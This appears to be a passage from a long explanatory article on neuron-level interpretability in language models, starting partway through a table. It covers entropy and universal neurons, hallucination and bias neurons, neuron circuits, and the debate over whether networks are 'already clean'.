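| Single-token neurons | Respond to one word or part of a word | First two layers |
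| Position neurons | Respond to how far into the text a token is | First three layers |
| Previous-token neurons | Respond to the token before, such as a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Syntax neurons | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular layers |
| Prediction neurons | Raise the scores of a related set of words, such as years | Second half of the model |
| Suppression neurons | Lower the scores of such a set | Last layers |

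Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that makes years less likely is therefore most active where a year is plausible, so its top examples alone would suggest the opposite of its effect. Gurnee and colleagues think several prediction and suppression neurons combine to estimate how likely a year is.

Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same model. Few of these duplicates have almost identical weights, so they are probably not simple copies. They may make different errors, which would partly cancel when the model adds up their contributions. Or they may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, in which case some universal neurons are polysemantic.

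A high correlation between models doesn't show that a neuron contributes to either model's performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) therefore ablated universal neurons and found that this significantly increased the loss, and that ablating those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. It also found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training. These results show that the neurons are useful, but not that each one does what its label suggests.

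### Neurons that regulate confidence

One neuron in the medium-sized GPT-2 had some of the largest weights in the model, yet its output vector had almost no direct effect on the scores of different words. This seemed contradictory because training penalises large weights. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words, so high entropy means low confidence.

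Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons act. An entropy neuron writes a large vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the word scores. This lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the word scores shrink. The normalisation also accounts for part of the self-repair after an ablation.

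Suppose only two words are plausible and their scores are 3 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the neuron doubles the length of the stream, the scores become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first word is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues chose six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small by their weights and replaced each one's activation with its average. They did this with the normalisation working as usual, then with its divisor fixed at the original value. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. This is a strong test because it blocks the proposed route and includes a comparison with other neurons.

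The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2. Normalisation explained about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also tests whether entropy neurons act through normalisation, using versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without it. If they do, ablating them in these versions should have little effect, and it left the loss almost unchanged. In models fine-tuned with normalisation still in place, ablating them had a smaller effect than in the originals, but a noticeable one. Fine-tuning therefore explains only part of the difference. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

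To examine when the neurons are active, Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 small a 100-token passage followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with great confidence. During the copy, they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first passage, and entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally limits the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition greatly reduced the neuron's activation.

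Another group, called token frequency neurons, shifts predictions towards or away from each word's general frequency. One such neuron in a Pythia model suppresses common words. Because the model tends to predict these words more often than they occur, suppressing them moves its predictions closer to the general frequencies.

Confidence neurons are named for their effect on the model's output and don't stand for anything a reader would find in the text. The evidence for that effect is better than the evidence for most neurons named after a concept.

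### British and American English

Researchers can sometimes work out what a neuron responds to without searching for examples. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of the layer's attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson showed that their combined input to a neuron is approximately a weighted sum of fixed contributions from earlier tokens, each depending on the token and its distance. The model's weights and one sample text are enough to estimate these contributions.

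For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "colour", "Labour", "BBC" and "whilst", and those with the lowest include "color", "Center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron thus appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" also have high contributions, probably because the tokeniser splits "recognise" and "emphasise" before "ise".

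This method avoids the bias of looking only at top examples, because it gives a contribution for every token in the vocabulary. But Gibson picked the neurons for their sensitivity to these heads, and other inputs can also activate them. The contributions also don't show how the model uses the neuron's output. An ablation could test this by measuring whether the model gets worse at choosing between "colour" and "color".

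### Prediction and intervention can favour different neurons

Many newer claims start from neurons that predict a behaviour, but these may not be the neurons that cause it. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared these two ways of identifying neurons. Their "neurons" are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two.

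In each model, the researchers identified between one and nine attention heads that the task depended on. They then ranked the dimensions of these heads causally, by how much setting a dimension to zero reduced the probability of the right answer, and correlationally, by how well a dimension's value distinguished the task's prompts from ordinary ones. The two rankings had the same top dimension only in Qwen3.5-4B.

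They also trained detectors on either the top causal dimension or the selected heads as a whole to recognise when a model was retrieving such information. They tested the detectors on similar prompts and then, without retraining, on internet records from another source. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Top dimension in both rankings | One dimension, similar prompts | One dimension, new source | Whole heads, new source |
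|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Different | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Different | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Different | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

On similar prompts, random dimensions of the same heads averaged between 0.63 and 0.75, so the chosen dimension was clearly special in four of the five models. But most of these results did not hold on the new source, even in the model where the rankings agreed. A perfect score on similar data is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a general function. MLP neurons might do better, because the architecture of a standard attention head does not favor individual dimensions.

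### Hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict when it will hallucinate, that is, give a plausible but false answer. It also reports that these neurons were already predictive in the base models, before any training as an assistant. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1% would be about 460 neurons, so the claim is about a group of neurons rather than a single one.

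Gao and colleagues chose the group because it predicted hallucinations, then intervened on it. The interventions linked the neurons to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a prompt too readily. Over-compliance could be one cause of hallucination, but it is a different and broader behaviour, so "over-compliance neurons" might better describe the neurons' causal effect.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested the claim on several models and datasets. Small groups of neurons again predicted hallucinations well. Suppressing them also changed accuracy significantly more than suppressing random neurons, so these neurons have some causal influence.

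However, the retest did not support the claim that these particular neurons are uniquely responsible. The selection method used an L1 penalty, as did the classifier that led to the sentiment unit, and it picked representatives of larger clusters of correlated neurons. The selected neurons also varied by subject, and none was selected for all three question sets. The method seems to find part of a distributed signal related to hallucination, not a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

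### Bias neurons

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* instead selected neurons by applying integrated gradients to questions about bias, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. The full set had 225 questions about race, gender and religion, but 45 were enough to find neurons that worked about as well.

Across three models, amplifying the selected neurons reduced measured bias more consistently than seven other methods did, although some individual scores got worse. It also avoided the large losses that several of the other methods caused on tests of common sense and scientific reasoning, which were used to check for side effects.

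This is good evidence that amplifying the group is useful, but weaker evidence that its neurons hold knowledge about bias. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, and the expected answer was "yes" for two of the three types, so a neuron that favours "yes" in general would score well on two thirds of the questions. A control would select neurons in the same way from yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects and amplify them. If that reduced bias just as much, the effect would have little to do with knowledge of bias.

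### Why some neurons have clear functions

Frequency may explain part of the pattern, as it did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The language of a text, for example, affects the prediction of nearly every token. Universal neurons are active less often than others in the same layer, but this doesn't settle whether frequency matters, because a neuron shared by many features will fire often even if each feature is rare.

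Gurnee and colleagues' study of sparse probing suggests another reason why French has its own neuron while word pairs such as "social security" share neurons. Only one word pair can end at a given token, so pairs can share neurons with little interference. A text can be both French and legal, so features like these would interfere more if they shared neurons. This doesn't explain why single words often have their own neurons, since a token can't be two words at once either.

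Describing a neuron by a small set of output words that it affects works in even fewer cases. This description fits prediction and suppression neurons well, but an entropy neuron changes the scores of all words, and the German neuron has much of its effect through later neurons.

Neurons with clear functions occur at many depths, but they are easier to test in the first and last layers. In the first layer, researchers can estimate a neuron's input from the weights. If they ablate a neuron in the last MLP layer, no later layer can compensate, because only the normalisation and the conversion into word scores remain. Easier testing may be part of the reason some of the best-understood neurons are at the two ends of the model.

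The best-supported functions are easy to measure on ordinary text. Researchers can automatically check the current token, its position, the language or the model's entropy on millions of tokens, which exposes errors that a few dozen examples would miss. Hallucination and bias are harder to define and occur less often. Even the clear functions seldom belong to a single neuron. GPT-2 small has several entropy neurons, and the largest Pythia model tested predicts French almost as well without its French neuron.

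## Can a model's behaviour be explained in terms of its neurons?

Even if few neurons have a clear function of their own, a group of them might explain how a model performs a particular task. Researchers call such a group, together with its connections, a circuit. Many have built circuits from SAE features because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large to be useful. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 of the nearly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to make a verb agree with its subject.

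### Testing a circuit

The model had to continue sentences such as "The parents" with "are" and not "is", or "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes". Arora and colleagues measured its preference as the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. They then used two established tests, both based on mean ablation:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with all neurons ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with all neurons ablated)

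completeness = (preference with only the circuit ablated − preference with all neurons ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with all neurons ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, lower completeness is better. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with all neurons ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves a preference of 0.8, its completeness is 0.2, so the other neurons can still produce a fifth of the behaviour. Both tests are needed because two separate groups of neurons may each be able to produce the behaviour alone, in which case each group is faithful but neither is complete.

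The 200 neurons account for the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, but not for everything it needs to write the verb. The test leaves attention intact, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. Mean ablation over similar sentences also preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the prediction that a verb comes next.

### Why earlier neuron circuits were so large

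Earlier comparisons with SAEs mostly used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Suppose only one neuron matters for a task. A circuit made of activations before the output projection needs only that neuron. After the projection, the neuron's contribution is a vector with thousands of mostly nonzero coordinates, and a circuit has to include a large share of them to reproduce it. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis of the activations, which the output coordinates lack.

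When Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, the circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. A newer method, RelP, closed the gap. It computes only one slope per neuron instead of adding up slopes at several points. It does this in a simplified copy of the model, where linear steps replace the nonlinear ones but give the same output for the input being studied.

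For example, part of a Llama neuron's activation comes from the function x × σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = 1, σ is 0.73, and so is the function's output. But the slope is 0.93, because increasing x also increases σ, so multiplying x by the slope would overstate x's contribution. RelP holds σ fixed at 0.73, which makes the slope 0.73 too, and multiplying x by it gives the exact output. RelP also holds attention weights and the normalisation divisor fixed. When the model multiplies two values, RelP gives each of them half the credit. Without this rule, both factors in 2 × 3 would get credit for the whole product, and the total would be 12 instead of 6.

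Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to select neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model. They selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each version of the task and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A small number of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

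### Sparse circuits can contain polysemantic neurons

A sparse circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but those neurons may also matter for other tasks. In the two-neuron layer that represents French, law and cookery, neuron 1 alone is a perfect circuit for recognising French. Keeping only neuron 1 preserves the whole score for French, and ablating it removes the whole score, so faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0. But neuron 1 also contributes to the scores for law and cookery.

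Researchers would have to ablate the 200 agreement neurons and test the model on many unrelated tasks to find out whether those neurons have other functions. If the same neurons were also part of circuits for arithmetic or translation, each circuit could be small and faithful even though every neuron in it was polysemantic.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked for intermediate reasoning steps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced these steps in a different model using features from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but span several layers.

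For the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these by hand because their machine-written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those in the earlier study.

The names fit the groups better than they fit individual neurons. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has to do with words ending in "un". The "capital" group includes a neuron for Washington, D.C. If the model represents Dallas through these neurons, it combines neurons that each respond to something else.

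To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the group carried the intermediate answer. Changing the "state" group never altered the top answer, but changing the other groups did, in ways that fitted their names. However, the researchers reported only one multiplier per group for this question, and multiplying activations by −4 can take them far outside their normal range. An effect at such values shows that a group can influence the answer, but not how much it normally does.

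One test changed the activation of only the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group, which was described as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. The test covered all 50 questions and multiplied the neuron's activation by values only from 0 to 2. In more than half of the questions, changing the activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

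This is strong evidence that one neuron can have a large and understandable effect, but it doesn't show that the neuron stores the name of any capital. The neuron works across many states, so it probably influences what kind of answer later parts of the model produce, while other components supply the specific name, such as Austin or Sacramento.

### What SAEs get wrong

The case for neurons also rests on the faults of SAEs. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain information that no feature captures. Circuit researchers often add this part to the circuit as an "error term". Arora and colleagues allowed error terms in the SAE circuits they compared with neurons, so those circuits could include units that nobody can interpret.

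The error can be substantial. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a leading SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that uses SAEs in many layers could lose more. Neel Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point, but that a rise in loss is hard to convert into computing power. The estimate also may not apply to newer SAEs.

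SAE features can also be less tidy than their labels suggest. In feature splitting, a larger SAE may divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of concepts it finds depends partly on the size the researchers chose. Feature absorption happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features at once. Suppose an SAE has one feature for capital cities and another for Paris. A text about Paris should activate both, but the SAE can use one fewer feature by including "capital city" in the Paris direction and leaving the general feature off. The "capital city" feature then responds to every capital except Paris, and its top examples won't reveal the exception.

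Neurons avoid these particular problems because they are part of the model and don't need to be reconstructed. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that researchers can remove the neurons they identify, and can repeat the same reading on a later version of the model without training a second network. The paper takes no position on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that some transcoder features closely track single neurons. For a typical feature in this group, the neuron's activation distinguishes a random token where the feature fires from a random token where it doesn't at least 97.7% of the time. This figure covers only features already matched with a neuron, so it isn't evidence that transcoder features in general are neurons. For the matched features, though, training a transcoder adds little to what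 can be learned from the neuron itself.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are a practical basis for circuits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are understandable as they are. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of early work on polysemantic neurons.

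Cammarata thinks that researchers mistook generalisation for superposition. In his account, a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones during training, which can lead to further concepts in turn. He calls this recursive generalisation. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". In recursive generalisation, concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas superposition would group almost any concepts that rarely occur together.

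Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a clear case of polysemanticity, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. These extra cases matter because people can almost always find something that two images have in common, so a label is more convincing if it also correctly predicts the response to images other than those that suggested it.

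Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable either. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. In the smaller ones, a neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds. Under superposition, one would expect each neuron in a smaller network to respond to more unrelated concepts.

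His main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one main function each, so the share of neurons with only one function may be much lower than 90%.

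Cammarata acknowledges that the result also depends on how the audit treats weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards such responses as related to the neuron's main function and gives more weight to strong activations. But as the earlier base-rate example showed, a good label for the strong activations can leave half of what a neuron writes to the residual stream unexplained.

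Cammarata contrasts these estimates with OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started and which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that the figures are not directly comparable. The models differ, and the 2023 project required a description to predict activations token by token. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Some of the increase from 1.7% must come from asking whether a neuron has one main meaning, rather than whether a description predicts its activations.

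IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of the disagreement is about how broad a single meaning can be. A neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" has related meanings if one knows its history, but a later layer that must act on only one of them still needs other neurons to tell them apart. Recursive generalisation could therefore explain which concepts share a neuron without showing that networks have enough neurons for all their features.

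Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron can play one role by itself and another in combination with other neurons, and a label for its own activations would leave out the second role.

The number of neurons one would have to understand is a separate problem. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire tested a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because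 the largest model has so many more neurons. This doesn't count against the claim that each neuron has one main job, but it does mean that a full account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

### The Lion King neurons

Cammarata's essay also includes an experiment on a group of neurons. As Yavuz (2026) describes it in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

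The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary, whether others could have the same effect, or what information the group carries. The public account doesn't specify how Goodfire removed the neurons or chose the size of the group.

Yavuz investigated these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. He did not test Goodfire's own neurons, because the 32-billion-parameter model was too large for his hardware.

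### A group that passes the usual tests

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He chose 12 neurons by how much setting them to zero reduced the right letter's lead over the wrong one. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the original 12 to zero reduced the lead by 24%.

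As a control, he then gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, and the lead hardly changed. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, the swap should have disrupted the answer.

The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. Their typical size was about 2.5, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Setting them to zero therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and mean ablation had almost no effect. One neuron was the most important for all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options. It may help the model with this question format, whatever the topic.

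Without the control, one could easily have called this a group of neurons for capitals, because it did far better than random neurons and worked on new questions. The same doubt applies to the Lion King group, since comparing it with random neurons can't show whether it carries any information about *The Lion King*.

### Several groups with the same effect

The second study used two-step questions. To answer "Scar" to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must first identify Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model could answer with enough confidence. He then copied the values of 12 neurons from the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the full question, at the last token only.

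| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Intermediate answer wins with 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Intermediate answer wins with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed, across questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where separate subsets each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

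The whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 questions where intervening on it changed the preferred answer, intervening on either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to change it. Yavuz concludes that a successful intervention on a group identifies one sufficient set of neurons, not the mechanism the model needs.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. This is expected because more subsets can overturn a small lead. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

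The effect of these neurons depended more on the question than in the first study. The same 12 neurons had little effect on other two-step questions, even with values copied from the matching first step. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the right answer's lead by 85% to 92%, about half the effect of values from the matching first step. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", not from inserting "Simba".

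It is also unclear whether the neurons represent Simba as a step in the reasoning. At the end of the first-step question, the model is about to write "Simba", so copying the neurons' activations from there may transfer only what makes the model write that word. In that case, the neurons would help the model produce an answer rather than get from Simba to Scar.

The study is a pilot, with at most 11 questions per model, models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and only one random comparison group per question. Larger models may behave differently, but the study gives a good reason to run content-matched controls on them too.

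### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to have sparse circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. A weight-sparse transformer has most of its weights fixed at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few other units. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). To find the circuit for a task, they removed parts of the trained model while trying to preserve its performance on that task.

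A circuit with fewer connections is easier to read, but it may misrepresent how the full model works. Suppose the full model decides whether a noun is plural by combining its ending with the word before it. If the ending alone is enough for the test sentences, the search may keep only the neurons that detect endings. The pruned model would then give the right answers by a simpler method than the full model uses. A completeness test might reveal the missing part, because the full model could still use the preceding word after the circuit is ablated. But neurons can also take on a different role once the search has removed their usual inputs, and neither test compares what the neurons do in the full and pruned models.

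*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a sparse model as a test bed for interpretability methods, reports faithfulness and completeness for 16 prompts. For 15 of them, at least one circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 or more. Completeness fell to 0.2 or less for 14, so on the other two prompts the neurons outside the circuit could still produce more than a fifth of the behaviour.
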